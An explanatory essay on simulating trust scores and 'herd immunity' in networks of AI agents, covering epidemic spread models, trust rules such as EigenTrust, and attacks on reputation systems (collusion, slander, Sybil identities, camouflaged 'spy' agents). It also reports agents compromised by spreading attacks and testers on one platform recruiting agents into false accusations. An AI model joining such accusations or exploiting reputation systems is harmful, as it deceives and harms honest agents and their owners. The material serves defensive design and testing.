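# Simulating trust and herd immunity in networks of AI agents

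## What the simulations are asked to show

An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which each agent has its own state and rules, and agents act on one another. The modeller specifies only how individuals behave, then runs the model to see what patterns emerge in the population, such as an outbreak or a shared habit. *Social network analysis and agent-based modeling in social epidemiology* recommends the technique where individuals learn and adapt, and where their effects on one another do not simply add up.

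An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task for its owner by using tools and exchanging messages, some of them with other agents. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, call security in networks of agents "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. Testing agents one at a time can therefore miss risks. Some people hope for the opposite, that fallible agents can form a population that protects itself, and some of them call this "herd immunity", a phrase borrowed from vaccination. Researchers can use simulations to examine both ideas before anyone connects thousands of real agents.

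### One round of a small simulation

A contact network is a record of who can influence whom. One example has six agents, labelled A to F. A, B and C all exchange messages with one another. Beyond C, the contacts run in a single line from C to D to E to F.

Each agent is in one state at a time. A susceptible agent behaves soundly, but an attack could compromise it. A compromised agent acts harmfully and may pass the harm on. A recovered agent was compromised but behaves soundly again and now resists the same attack. Agents A and B start compromised; C, E and F start susceptible; and D has a safeguard that blocks the attack completely.

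The states come from the standard epidemic model, but modellers differ on how to classify the vaccinated. *Protecting the Herd* counts them among the recovered, while *Evolutionary vaccination dynamics under higher-order reinforcement pressure* (2026) excludes them from the epidemic. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026), which applies the scheme to AI agents, gives the vaccinated their own state. It also lets their protection decay and lets recovered agents become susceptible again. Letting immunity lapse seems sensible for AI agents, since an owner may swap an agent's model or wipe its memory at any time.

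Now the update. The influenza model in *Evolutionary vaccination dynamics* has a rule that serves here too. If each compromised contact has a chance p of passing on the harm in one round, a susceptible agent with n compromised contacts becomes compromised with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p is 0.3. C has two compromised contacts, so its chance of becoming compromised is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. E and F have none, so their chance is zero. Each compromised agent has a 0.1 chance of recovering. The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each agent whose state might change. C's number is 0.37, which is below 0.51, so C becomes compromised. B's number is 0.05, which is below 0.1, so B recovers, while A's is 0.82, so A stays as it was. All the chances depend on the states at the start of the round, so the order in which the program updates the agents doesn't matter.

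At the end of the round, the program records that two agents are compromised, one has recovered, and three of the six have been compromised at some point. It repeats the round until no compromised agent remains. A second run with other random draws will end differently, so modellers run the simulation many times and report the spread of outcomes.

In *EpidemIQs* (2025), language-model agents carry out the epidemic modelling themselves. One test used a network of 10,000 nodes joined by 17,587 links, or about 3.5 contacts per node. The program fixed the immune nodes in advance, infected five of the others at random, and recorded the number of nodes in each state over time.

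So far C is equally open to everyone. A trust score changes that by setting how far one agent will rely on another. Suppose C gives A a score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.2, and each one's chance of passing harm to C is multiplied by its score. The two chances become 0.27 and 0.06, and C's risk for the round falls from 0.51 to 1 − 0.73 × 0.94, or about 0.31. Most of the remaining risk comes from A, the contact C trusts. After the round, C may lower A's score and may report its experience to D, which has never dealt with A.

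"Bad agent" is a broader term than "compromised agent" and covers any agent that behaves harmfully, whether its maker designed it that way, an attacker took it over, or it is faulty. A bad agent does not necessarily spread its harmful behavior to other agents. For example, a selling agent that takes payment and delivers nothing harms its buyers but does not turn them into bad agents.

### Three claims under one name

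Even epidemiologists use the term "herd immunity" inconsistently. Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011), in *Herd Immunity*, found that some authors use it for the proportion of a population that is immune, others for the threshold proportion at which infections start to decline, and others for a pattern of immunity that keeps a new infection from invading. The term is used even more loosely for AI agents, where it covers at least three claims about different mechanisms.

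**Resistant agents break chains of compromise.** This claim is the closest to medical herd immunity: harm passes from agent to agent until it reaches agents that neither catch it nor forward it. *Cowpox* (2025) describes a defence for groups of agents that process both images and text. It reports that an "immune barrier" spared additional agents in simulated populations of 128 to 512, though the share spared seemed to decline as the population grew. The mathematics is that of epidemics, and its central quantity is the reproduction number, the average number of agents that one compromised agent compromises while nearly all others are still susceptible.

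**Shared reputation leaves bad agents without partners.** Only information needs to spread for this to work. Say an honest agent earns 3 units from an exchange and a cheat earns 5. If a fraction q of the cheat's later partners have seen its record and refuse to deal, its average earnings fall to 5(1 − q), which is less than 3 once q passes 0.4. This threshold depends on incentives and the reach of reports, not on a reproduction number. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a broadly similar system on an internal platform, where more than 100 agents vote one another's posts up and down and a low score restricts an agent's access to certain tools. The calculation assumes that reports are true, but testers on the same platform got agents to join in false accusations against a sound agent.

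**A settled majority withstands a committed minority.** A committed minority consists of agents that always push the same position. The "harm" here is a change of convention or opinion, which usually takes more than one contact. Suppose an agent switches only when at least two of its last three partners used the rival position. If a fifth of all partners push that position, the chance of a switch is about 10%; if two fifths do, it is about 35%. Doubling the share of such partners therefore more than triples the chance of a switch, whereas under the rule for compromise given above, doubling the number of compromised contacts can at most double the risk. There is some experimental evidence that language-model agents can settle on a convention. *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes a 2025 experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in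 which groups of 24 such agents, rewarded in pairs for choosing the same letter, converged on a common choice. The researchers set the rules and the rewards but not the winning letter.

Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. A population might stop every self-spreading attack and still be full of cheats who find partners. It might also hold firmly to a harmful convention.

### Indirect protection

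Herd immunity is more than the sum of individual safeguards because it includes indirect protection, the fall in risk to unprotected agents that comes from protecting others. In the six-agent example, E and F have no safeguards of their own, but the attack can reach them only through D, whose safeguard blocks it.

*Herd immunity and herd effect* (2000) proposes a different usage, in which "herd immunity" means the immune share of the population and "herd effect" means the benefit to everyone else. A population in which half the members are immune would then have a herd immunity of 50%, whether or not the other half benefits. This usage is tidy, but it would reduce the claim that a population protects itself to a count of safeguards.

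The difference is easy to miss in a simulation's headline result. Suppose an attack compromises 80% of the unprotected agents in a population of 1,000, whatever the coverage (the share of agents that are protected). With no protection, 800 agents are compromised. If 500 are perfectly protected, the attack compromises 80% of the other 500, or 400 agents. The total falls from 80% to 40% of the population, but there is no herd immunity, because each unprotected agent still faces the same 80% risk.

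We should expect this result when the harm reaches each agent separately from outside, for instance when every agent reads the same poisoned web page and none passes anything on. Tetanus is a medical example. *Challenges in Establishing Vaccine Induced Herd Immunity through Age Specific Community Vaccinations* describes it as infectious but not contagious. People do not catch it from one another, so vaccinating one person does not protect a neighbour.

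If the harm does pass between agents, protecting half of them might also cut the risk to the rest, for example from 80% to 50%. The table compares this invented case with the other.

| 1,000 agents | Risk to an unprotected agent | Compromised in all | Agents spared per agent protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None protected | 80% | 800 | – |
| 500 protected, harm comes only from outside | 80% | 400 | 0.8 |
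| 500 protected, harm passes between agents | 50% | 250 | 1.1 |

The last column follows *Local risk perception enhances epidemic control*, which divides the infections averted by the number of vaccines given, using averages over 500 simulated epidemics, and takes a value above 1 as a sign of indirect protection. That sign is reliable, but indirect protection can also occur when the value is below 1. If the risk to unprotected agents had fallen only to 70%, the total would be 350 and the ratio 0.9, even though every unprotected agent had become safer. A better threshold in this example is 0.8, the value that direct protection produces on its own. It is better still to report the risk among the unprotected separately, and to choose the protected agents at random so that the two groups do not differ in how exposed they were to begin with.

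Total mortality is sometimes enough to reveal herd immunity. *Global control of COVID-19* describes a 1923 experiment in which Topley and Wilson exposed cages of mice to a bacterium. Mortality was 96.7% in cages of unimmunised mice, about 33.3% in cages of immunised mice, and 56.7% in mixed cages, where a third of the mice had been vaccinated. If vaccination had protected only the vaccinated mice, mortality in the mixed cages would have been about 76%. Unusually high survival among the vaccinated mice cannot explain the whole gap, because even if none of them had died, the others, dying at 96.7%, would have brought total mortality to 64%. Chance aside, the unvaccinated mice in the mixed cages must have died less often than those in the unimmunised cages.

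Herd immunity depends on what a safeguard does to transmission. Fine and colleagues point out that a vaccine that prevented disease but changed neither the risk of infection nor infectiousness would give no herd immunity. Similarly, a guard that stops an AI agent from carrying out a harmful instruction but lets it forward the message would protect that agent but not its contacts. Fine and colleagues also discuss malaria vaccines that would block onward transmission without protecting the recipient, much as a filter on outgoing messages would. Agents that have only indirect protection remain just as easy to compromise if an attack reaches them by another route.

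The same test is worth applying to shared reputation, which could help or harm agents that never look at the scores. These agents may benefit because cheats give up and leave, or they may be cheated more often because cheats refused by everyone else concentrate on them.

### Agents of different owners on shared platforms

These questions mattered less while one company ran all the agents in a system and could inspect or switch off any of them, but that is changing. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes an open standard that lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks. Google announced the standard in April 2025 and later handed it to the Linux Foundation. An agent using it sees only what the other agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools. It therefore has little basis for judging the other agent except a record of past dealings, which a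 trust score is meant to supply.

Support for the standard is much wider than its use. Exame reports that more than 150 organisations supported it by April 2026, while Rijo reports that 5 out of 22 AI firms use it. Much of the contact between agents of different owners still takes place in pilots and experiments. Exame describes a trial in which agents of the distributor Gordon Food Service and its supplier Tyson Foods exchanged product and sales information. It also describes an internal market at the AI company Anthropic, where agents acting for 69 employees closed 186 deals. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about* (2026) describes 14 agents that met in a chatroom while their owners, who were tech founders and investors, had dinner.

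These small meetings lack things that a self-protecting population would seem to need. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that participants in an open network may not share an identity provider, a reputation system or a means of audit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a compromise can start with another organisation's agent and travel along a path that the receiving organisation can neither see nor control. More hopefully, Microsoft Research saw a small fraction of agents on its platform adopt security habits that limited how far attacks spread. Whether this counts as herd immunity depends on how much safer the remaining agents became.

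### The order of work

A simulation meant to settle such a question starts with a claim specific enough for a result to contradict, such as "protecting half the agents at random lowers the risk to the others from 80% to below 60%". "The network is resilient" is too vague. If the modeller waits until after the runs to write the claim, some measure will probably have improved, and it is tempting to call that improvement herd immunity.

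The modeller next makes three choices: the trust rule, which sets how agents raise, lower and pass on their scores; the spread model, which sets how an agent becomes compromised and whether it recovers; and the contact network. These choices interact, since a trust rule that cuts off a suspected agent also removes a link along which harm could spread. The modeller then runs the simulation many times with and without the protection, keeping everything else the same.

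The agents in *EpidemIQs* confirmed the number of nodes and links and the exact vaccination coverage before the runs, and verified that each run began with exactly five infected, unvaccinated nodes. Such checks catch programming errors but not wrong assumptions about how agents behave. Fine and colleagues warn that "models are just tautologies of their assumptions" and need sound field data behind them. The simulation should therefore also be compared with observations of real agents that were not used to build it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call for more open-ended simulations and for studies of how well they match real deployments.

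## Choosing a trust rule and testing it against bad agents

A trust rule turns experience into trust scores, and rules differ mainly in whose experience counts. An agent can use only its own experience, add what its acquaintances report, or use ratings from the entire network. Drawing on more agents' experience lets it judge more strangers, but gives bad agents more ways to influence the scores.

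### Scores from an agent's own dealings

Under the beta rule, an agent counts its good and bad outcomes with a partner and computes

(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

Eight good outcomes and two bad ones give a score of 9/12, or 0.75. The name comes from the beta distribution in statistics. If the agent starts by treating every rate of good behaviour between 0 and 1 as equally likely and updates on each outcome, the score is its average estimate of the partner's rate. The added 1 and 2 keep the score from jumping to an extreme on little evidence, so one good outcome gives 0.67 rather than 1.

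A stranger scores 0.5, so the results depend heavily on the minimum score agents require of a partner. If they deal only with partners above 0.6, nobody gets a first deal and trading in the simulated market never begins. If they accept anyone above 0.4, every newcomer gets a chance, including the cheats. A finding that trust "collapsed" or "flourished" may therefore reflect little more than the choice of threshold.

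The rule also assumes that a partner behaves well at a steady rate and that all outcomes matter equally. Bad agents can exploit both assumptions.

### Trust along a chain

In a large population, most pairs of agents have never dealt with each other. Trust propagation estimates the trust between them from other agents' reports, most simply by multiplying the trust values along a chain. If A trusts B, B trusts C and C trusts D, each at 0.75, then A trusts C at about 0.56 and D at about 0.42.

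Discounting by multiplication makes weak evidence in D's favour count against D. The only report about D is favourable, yet D scores below the 0.5 that a total stranger gets, so an agent that ranks partners by score would choose the stranger over D.

Subjective logic, which Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, credit to Jøsang, avoids this by recording uncertainty as a number of its own. An opinion has three parts, which add up to 1:

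- belief = good / (good + bad + 2)
- disbelief = bad / (good + bad + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (good + bad + 2)

Eight good outcomes and two bad ones give a belief of 0.67, a disbelief of 0.17 and an uncertainty of 0.17. To get a single score, the agent counts half the uncertainty as belief, which gives 0.75, the same as the beta rule. Two good outcomes and no bad ones also score 0.75, but the uncertainty is 0.5 because the score is based on only two outcomes.

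To pass an opinion along a chain, A multiplies B's belief and disbelief about C by its own belief in B, and counts the rest as uncertainty. The table shows the results for a chain where every link has eight good outcomes and two bad ones.

| Links | Score by multiplication | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score by subjective logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
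| 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

As the chain gets longer, the product falls towards zero, while the subjective-logic score moves back towards 0.5, the score for a stranger. The second result seems right, since A knows hardly anything about an agent at the end of a very long chain.

Both methods assume that an agent that behaves well also reports honestly. But an agent might do good work and lie about its rivals, so a careful simulation keeps separate scores for conduct and reports. Reports can also share a source. If B and C both recommend D because they heard about it from E, A has only one piece of evidence, but a rule that adds up recommendations will count it twice.

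### Distrust and missing trust

The beta rule gives a score of 0.5 both to an agent with no record and to one with 50 good outcomes and 50 bad ones. Subjective logic also assigns each an uncertainty, which is 1 for the unknown agent and about 0.02 for the other. This difference matters because a small trial deal is a sensible way to learn about an unknown agent, but an agent would learn almost nothing from another deal with a partner that cheats half the time.

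In *Joint Trust-Distrust Structure Shapes Belief Propagation and Collective Dynamics*, Khanjanianpak and Lin (2026) score trust and distrust separately, each from 0 to 1, so that one agent can hold both towards another. It might trust a supplier's deliveries but distrust its invoices. Net trust is trust minus distrust. Contradiction is trust plus distrust minus 1, which is high when both are strong and negative when both are weak. An agent that has heard a lot and is confused might have a trust of 0.8 and a distrust of 0.7, which gives a net trust of 0.1 and a contradiction of 0.5. An agent that has heard almost nothing might have a trust of 0.15 and a distrust of 0.05, which gives the same net trust but a contradiction of −0.8.

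They also adopt terms from Marsh and Dibben that help in interpreting results. *Distrust* means expecting the other agent to act against one's interests. *Untrust* is positive trust that is too low to act on. *Mistrust* is a change in the relationship, such as after a betrayal.

In Khanjanianpak and Lin's simulations, a neighbour can influence an agent's beliefs only if net trust is above one threshold and contradiction is below another. If 30% of relationships qualify, an agent with 20 contacts can be influenced by about six of them. Whether the population agrees or splits into camps depends heavily on how many neighbours qualify, which depends on how closely trust and distrust are correlated. Two simulations with the same average trust could therefore end very differently. Filters like this can also limit the influence of an agent that never changes its mind.

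The modeller still has to decide what agents do with reports from a source they distrust. Ignoring those reports is safer than believing the opposite, because a known liar could otherwise ruin a rival by praising it. The chain rule of subjective logic takes the safer approach. When B reports on C, the rule turns A's distrust of B into uncertainty about C.

### EigenTrust and the whole network

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a rule that uses everyone's ratings at once. The rule was designed for file-sharing networks, where users' computers ("peers") download from one another and some peers hand out fake files.

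1. Each peer subtracts its bad outcomes with another peer from its good ones and replaces any negative result with zero.
2. It divides these numbers by their total, so that the ratings it gives add up to 1. Otherwise a bad peer could give its friends ratings in the millions.
3. A peer's global trust is the sum of the ratings it receives, each weighted by the global trust of the rater. Everyone's trust depends on everyone else's, so the program starts from a guess and repeats the step until the numbers settle.
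4. In every round, a fixed share of all trust, *a*, goes back to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the founders of the network.

In symbols, if **t** lists the trust of every peer, C holds the ratings, and **p** divides the restart among the pre-trusted peers, each round computes

**t**(new) = (1 − a) Cᵀ **t** + a **p**.

A peer's trust is the share of time a hypothetical visitor would spend there while walking through the network. The visitor chooses each next peer with probabilities equal to the ratings and occasionally jumps back to a pre-trusted peer. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the trust values settled within 10 rounds.

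Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks. Because the rule changes negative results to zero, it cannot distinguish a peer that cheated from a peer nobody has met. The scores are also shares of a fixed total, so two equal scores may belong to two excellent peers or two mediocre ones.

An example with four agents shows why the restart matters. A rates B 0.9 and C 0.1, and B rates A 1. C and D rate only each other, as a cheat and its accomplice might.

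Without a restart, trust can enter the pair C and D but never leave. If all four agents start with 0.25, A and B together hold half the trust at first. Each round, a tenth of A's trust goes to C. A and B together hold about 17% of the total after 20 rounds and less than 5% after 44. In the long run, C and D hold all of it because of a single rating of 0.1.

Now let a fifth of all trust return to A in each round. The settled values satisfy

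- A = 0.2 + 0.8 B
- B = 0.8 × 0.9 A
- C = 0.8 × (0.1 A + D)
- D = 0.8 C

and the solution is about 0.47 for A, 0.34 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.08 for D. The pair now holds about 19%.

That is still a large share for one weak recommendation. Trust that enters the pair circulates there for 1/0.2 = 5 rounds on average before the restart removes it, so the accomplices multiply whatever they receive from outside by five. A restart of 0.5 would cut the pair's share to about 6%, but the scores would then depend more on how near an agent is to A and less on the rest of the network's experience. The choice of pre-trusted agents matters even more. If C shares the restart equally with A, the pair's share rises from 19% to 59%. Kamvar and colleagues therefore insist that no pre-trusted peer may belong to a malicious group, though they leave open how to ensure this.

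### Bad behaviours that a test should include

A trust rule that works against simple cheats may fail against cleverer ones, so a simulation should test it against several kinds of bad agent.

An agent that always cheats is the easiest kind of bad agent to handle. Ten bad outcomes and no good ones bring its beta score down to 0.08, and agents that have a record of its behavior soon stop dealing with it.

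An agent can also build a good record and then cheat. After 98 good outcomes its beta score is 0.99, and it takes 99 consecutive bad outcomes to push the score below 0.5. The usual remedy is to forget old outcomes gradually. If each new outcome reduces the weight of all older ones by 10%, seven bad outcomes are enough. But forgetting also helps the cheat, because a single good outcome then lifts the score back above 0.5, and the agent can alternate between good and bad outcomes indefinitely. A reliable agent that an attacker takes over also produces good outcomes followed by bad ones. It keeps the trust it had earned, and its score doesn't fall until the harm begins.

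Colluding agents praise one another, as C and D do in the example, while slanderers invent complaints about other agents. If an agent with eight good outcomes and two bad ones receives ten invented complaints, and the others pool reports without checking them, its score drops from 0.75 to 0.41. EigenTrust limits slander by setting negative ratings to zero, so a slanderer can only withhold its own praise. This also discards true warnings.

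An agent can erase a bad record by rejoining under a new name. A cheat with a trust score of 0.08 goes back to 0.5 when it returns as a stranger. Starting newcomers at zero removes the incentive to do this, but honest newcomers then need another way to get a first chance.

A party with Sybil identities can do several of these things at once. Its false identities can praise one another, slander competitors and replace any identity that gets caught. They can also take trial deals meant for newcomers. If 1,000 false identities compete with 10 honest newcomers, the honest ones get about 1% of the deals.

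For each behaviour, the results should include both how much harm honest agents suffer and how many of them the rule shuts out by mistake, because a rule that trusts nobody does very well on harm alone. The simulated bad agents should also have access to the rule and adapt to it, since real ones probably will.

### EigenTrust's own experiments

Kamvar and colleagues simulated four kinds of bad peer and only discussed two more. Their experiments are over two decades old and concern fake music files, but few later tests of trust rules cover as many behaviours.

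The standard network had 60 good peers, 3 pre-trusted peers and 42 bad ones. Each experiment ran for 30 cycles of 50 query rounds and recalculated trust after every cycle. The results are averages over five experiments. The set-up favoured the attackers. Bad peers connected to the best-connected members of the network and answered many of the popular queries. Good peers also served a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. For comparison, the same network ran without scores, and each peer chose at random among those that offered a file.

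In a test with 20 good peers and no bad ones, always downloading from the most trusted source sent almost all traffic to one peer, and which peer it was varied between runs. A peer that happened to get early downloads gained trust, which led to more downloads. The designers therefore made a peer's chance of selection proportional to its trust, with a 10% chance of choosing a peer that had none. The busiest peer then served about 8% of the downloads, and the protection against bad files was no worse.

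When malicious peers always served fake files, the trust scores held fakes to about 10% of downloads. Collusion hardly helped the attackers. With 40% of peers in a malicious group, fakes made up around 87% of downloads without the scores and around 10% with them. The scores withstood collusion because of the pre-trusted peers. Without those peers, colluding raised the attackers' trust considerably.

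Bad peers did more damage when they camouflaged themselves by serving some genuine files. Twenty bad peers among 53 good ones did the most damage when half of the files they served were genuine, which made 28% of downloads fake. The attackers did even better when some bad peers acted as "spies" that served only genuine files and gave all their trust to accomplices that served only fakes. With about 500 genuine uploads, this scheme produced around 5,000 fake downloads, compared with about 2,500 for camouflage. The spies exploit the assumption that peers who behave well also report honestly. Because they never serve a fake, further experience with them doesn't expose the scheme.

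Kamvar and colleagues report that EigenTrust works even when 70% of peers belong to a malicious group. This figure assumes that the program computes the scores correctly. In the decentralised version, several other peers compute each peer's score and settle disagreements by majority vote, and a group with over 40% of the network could sway the vote. They thought a group of that size was unlikely, except through Sybil identities, but the system as a whole might fail at a malicious share considerably lower than 70%.

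They discussed Sybil identities only in theory. An attacker who replaces each identity after one fake upload can take over the 10% of traffic set aside for unknown peers, so good newcomers are almost never chosen. They proposed making it harder to join, for instance by requiring a puzzle that people can solve and computers can't. Such a puzzle would be poorly suited to a population of AI agents, because it is designed to keep out software, which includes every legitimate member.

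The other behaviour that Kamvar and colleagues did not simulate was sending a virus with every hundredth file. They concede that EigenTrust does not address it, and their own settings suggest that it could rate a peer that does this above an honest one. In 100 transactions, the virus peer has 99 good outcomes and 1 bad one, for a net rating of 98, while an honest peer that errs 5% of the time has a net rating of 90. Because one leaked password can outweigh a thousand useful answers, a trust rule for AI agents would have to weight outcomes by their severity.

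These experiments also don't show whether shared reputation indirectly protects peers who don't use it. Either every good peer used the scores or none did, so there was no group without scores that could benefit from others using them. A simple test would be to give the scores to half of the good peers and count the fakes that the other half download.

### Which rules can resist Sybil identities

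Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large class of formulas, the symmetric reputation functions, cannot solve the Sybil problem. As the computer scientist Jonathan Traupman explains, a function is symmetric if relabelling the agents leaves their reputations unchanged, so an agent's score depends only on the pattern of ratings. EigenTrust without pre-trusted peers is symmetric.

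Suppose a cheat, M, ranks below a respected agent, J. M creates a false copy of every agent in the network and has the copies rate one another exactly as the originals do. The ratings now form two identical halves. A symmetric function cannot distinguish the real half from the false one, so it must give J's copy the same score as J. M now controls an identity that ranks as high as J, without having done any honest work. This attack works on every symmetric function except those that give every agent the same score, which are useless.

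A rule that resists Sybil identities therefore has to compute trust starting from particular agents. It can use the same starting agents for everyone, as EigenTrust does with its restart, or let each agent compute its own scores starting from itself. In the second case, a simulation can't report a single reputation for each agent, because the same agent may be trustworthy by A's scores and unknown by F's.

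A fixed point of view is necessary but not sufficient, as the four-agent example shows. Suppose D does not exist and C rates nobody. EigenTrust treats an agent that rates nobody as if it trusted the pre-trusted agents, so C's trust flows back to A, and C ends up with about 4.4% of the total. If C then creates D as a false identity and the two rate each other, C's own share more than doubles, to 10.5%.

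Cheng and Friedman also set out conditions under which asymmetric functions are safe. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) discusses Cheng and Friedman's two standards. Under value Sybil-proofness, no false identity can get a higher score than its creator had. Under rank Sybil-proofness, no false identity can overtake an agent that used to rank above its creator.

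A rule based on maximum flow meets both standards. It treats each rating as the width of a pipe and scores an agent by how much could flow to it from the judging agent. In the example, the only pipe from A into the pair has a width of 0.1, so C scores 0.1. No identity behind C can score more, whatever ratings they give one another.

But a hundred identities behind C would each score 0.1. If a score of 0.1 is enough to obtain one small favour, C can collect a hundred favours instead of one. Stannat and colleagues therefore measure the attack differently, dividing the total score of all the attacker's identities by the score the attacker would have earned with only one. If this ratio grows without limit as identities are added, the attack is "strongly beneficial". For maximum flow in the example, the ratio equals the number of identities. For EigenTrust, it stays at about 4.2 however many identities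 C adds to its closed circle.

| Rule in the four-agent example | Attacker with one identity | Total for 2 identities | Total for 100 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow from A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 10.0 |
| EigenTrust, restart of 0.2 to A | 0.044 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

EigenTrust looks much better here, but scores only measure indirectly what an attacker can take. Stannat and colleagues point out that scores in personalised PageRank, a close relative of EigenTrust, can never exceed 1, yet an attacker can still draw unlimited work from the network by creating a single false identity and exchanging very large ratings with it. A simulation can count that work directly, so there is good reason to run one even when a theorem is available.

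It is easy to overstate both what trust rules can do and what they can't. Seuken and Parkes argued in 2011 that any rule with three reasonable-sounding properties lets an attacker gain infinitely more than it contributes. Stannat and colleagues found that the proof omitted the honest work an attacker does to gain trust in the first place. Their conclusion no longer followed once that work was counted, and Stannat and colleagues report that Seuken and Parkes agreed.

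Later designs mostly try to limit the damage from bad agents. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off between working for many purposes, needing no trusted party and resisting Sybil identities, and its system is designed to tolerate such identities rather than exclude them. The protocol in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* limits the worst-case damage from each malicious or incompetent user to an amount that does not depend on the size of the community. If identities are free, though, an attacker may still do a lot of damage by creating many of them. Traupman discusses charging for entry, but it is difficult to find a price that deters someone who wants hundreds of accounts without putting off someone who wants one.

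A simulation should therefore have an explicit setting for how hard it is to create an identity. A result such as "the network tolerates 30% bad agents" means little if an attacker can reach 30% by registering more accounts.

### A competition between trust rules

Designers usually test their trust rules in their own simulations, against bad agents they chose themselves. In *A specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed*, Fullam, Klos and colleagues complained that trust models had multiplied without common benchmarks. Their testbed put rival agents into the same game.

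The agents play art appraisers. Each has a different level of expertise in ten historical eras, and clients pay $100 per appraisal. When a painting falls outside its expertise, an agent can buy an opinion from a competitor for $10, and for $1 it can buy a report on how reliable another competitor is. The seller may lie or do careless work. More accurate appraisals bring more clients in the next round, and the agent with the most money at the end wins.

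*The ART of IAM*, by Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, describes IAM, the agent that won the 2006 competition against 16 other entries. In the final, five agents played 10 games of 60 rounds, and IAM made about 28% more profit than the runner-up.

IAM's trust rule was a statistical test that compared each competitor's actual errors with how large an honest appraiser's errors could be in the worst case. If a competitor gave five opinions in a row that were so far off that even the least competent honest agent would have less than a 1% chance of doing the same, it was almost certainly lying. When the probability that a competitor was cheating exceeded 60%, IAM ignored its opinions but kept buying them to collect more evidence. Above 95%, it stopped buying them. This is more careful than counting good and bad outcomes because it allows for honest incompetence. IAM took 10,601 opinions from one accurate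 competitor and fewer than 450 from each of the others.

Four of the five finalists spent nothing on reputation reports, and the fifth spent about 1% of its costs on them. Teacy and colleagues give two reasons. Each game had only five agents, so each agent could soon judge the others from experience. The rules also required a reputation report to be a number between 0 and 1 without defining what the number meant, so one agent's 0.7 could be another's 0.4. For the same reasons, a simulation with only a handful of AI agents will probably understate the value of shared reputation, and pooled scores are of little use until the agents agree on what the scores mean.

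IAM punished cheats by selling them worthless appraisals that cost it one cent to produce, and by giving them random numbers when they asked for reputation reports. That made sense for IAM, but in a network where agents pass reports on, an honest agent that gives cheats random reports becomes a source of false information. Any agent it punishes by mistake also has good reason to classify it as a bad agent.

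The official result may also be partly due to a payment error. All five finalists sent more opinions than they were paid for, and Teacy and colleagues could not tell whether the testbed or the agents were at fault. If every opinion had been paid for, IAM would still have won, but by about 4% instead of 28%, and two of the other finalists would have dropped to the bottom. Teacy and colleagues do not claim that the recalculated ranking is the right one, but the unnoticed error was large enough to change the order of a table that people might have read as a ranking of trust rules.

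The competition measured how much one agent earned against four particular rivals, so even with perfect accounts we could not infer how safe a population would be if every agent used IAM's rule. An agent could win by exploiting trusting competitors, which is the opposite of what a self-protecting population needs.

### Reputation among language-model agents

Most of this evidence comes from agents that follow a few fixed rules. Agents built on language models can explain a complaint, argue about it or believe a false one, and there are still few experimental results on trust rules among them. NYU Shanghai's *The Good, the Bad, and the Undecided* addresses this gap by using large simulated societies of such agents to study how harmful behaviour spreads and to evaluate reputation systems and peer reporting as remedies. The project description gives no results. Slander was a practical problem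 on Microsoft Research's live platform, where testers recruited agents into making false accusations.

Work on the tools that AI agents use is somewhat further along. Sharma and colleagues, at the telecoms company Ericsson, consider mobile networks in which one vendor's agent relies on another vendor's tool. If the tool starts giving bad advice, its owner may restrict it internally while the other vendor's agents unknowingly keep using it. They propose a shared trust record for each tool. A restricted tool must go through a period of monitored rehabilitation before it can be fully trusted again, which prevents a cheat from regaining trust after one good outcome. A loss of trust also spreads to whatever depends on the tool, but it weakens at each step so that one fault doesn't cause trust to collapse across the whole network. With a damping factor of one half, for instance, a drop of 0.4 becomes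 0.2 one step away and 0.1 two steps away.

In the simulations, shared notices cut the time a fault spreads undetected from hours to nearly nothing. This is roughly what one would expect, since they compare immediate notice with no notice. The harder cases are when the owner doesn't know about the fault or would rather not tell its customers.

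## Calculating how much protection stops an outbreak

If resistant agents break chains of compromise, it should be possible to calculate how many a population needs. Epidemiologists have a short formula for this, and several papers now apply it to AI agents. The formula assumes that agents meet at random and that exposures are independent, which is rarely quite true. Calculating the threshold before running a simulation is still useful, because a large gap between it and the simulated result points to either a programming error or something interesting about the network.

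### From R to a coverage threshold

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of other agents that one compromised agent compromises early in an outbreak. It is the product of the agent's contacts per round, the chance that a contact passes on the harm, and the number of rounds the agent stays compromised. An agent that contacts 2 others per round, with a 15% chance each time, and stays compromised for 10 rounds has an R of 3. The standard epidemic model, which *When Small Acts Scale* (2025) summarises, combines the first two quantities into a transmission rate β and divides it by a recovery rate γ, so R = β/γ. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) calls much the same quantity an "amplification factor".

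Now suppose that a share v of the agents has complete protection. If agents meet at random, the same share of the attempts reach protected agents and fail. With an R of 3 and a coverage of one third, each compromised agent still compromises 2 others, and the outbreak doubles with every generation. With a coverage of 70% it compromises only 0.9 others, so each generation is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. The condition for dying out is

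R × (1 − v) < 1, or v > 1 − 1/R.

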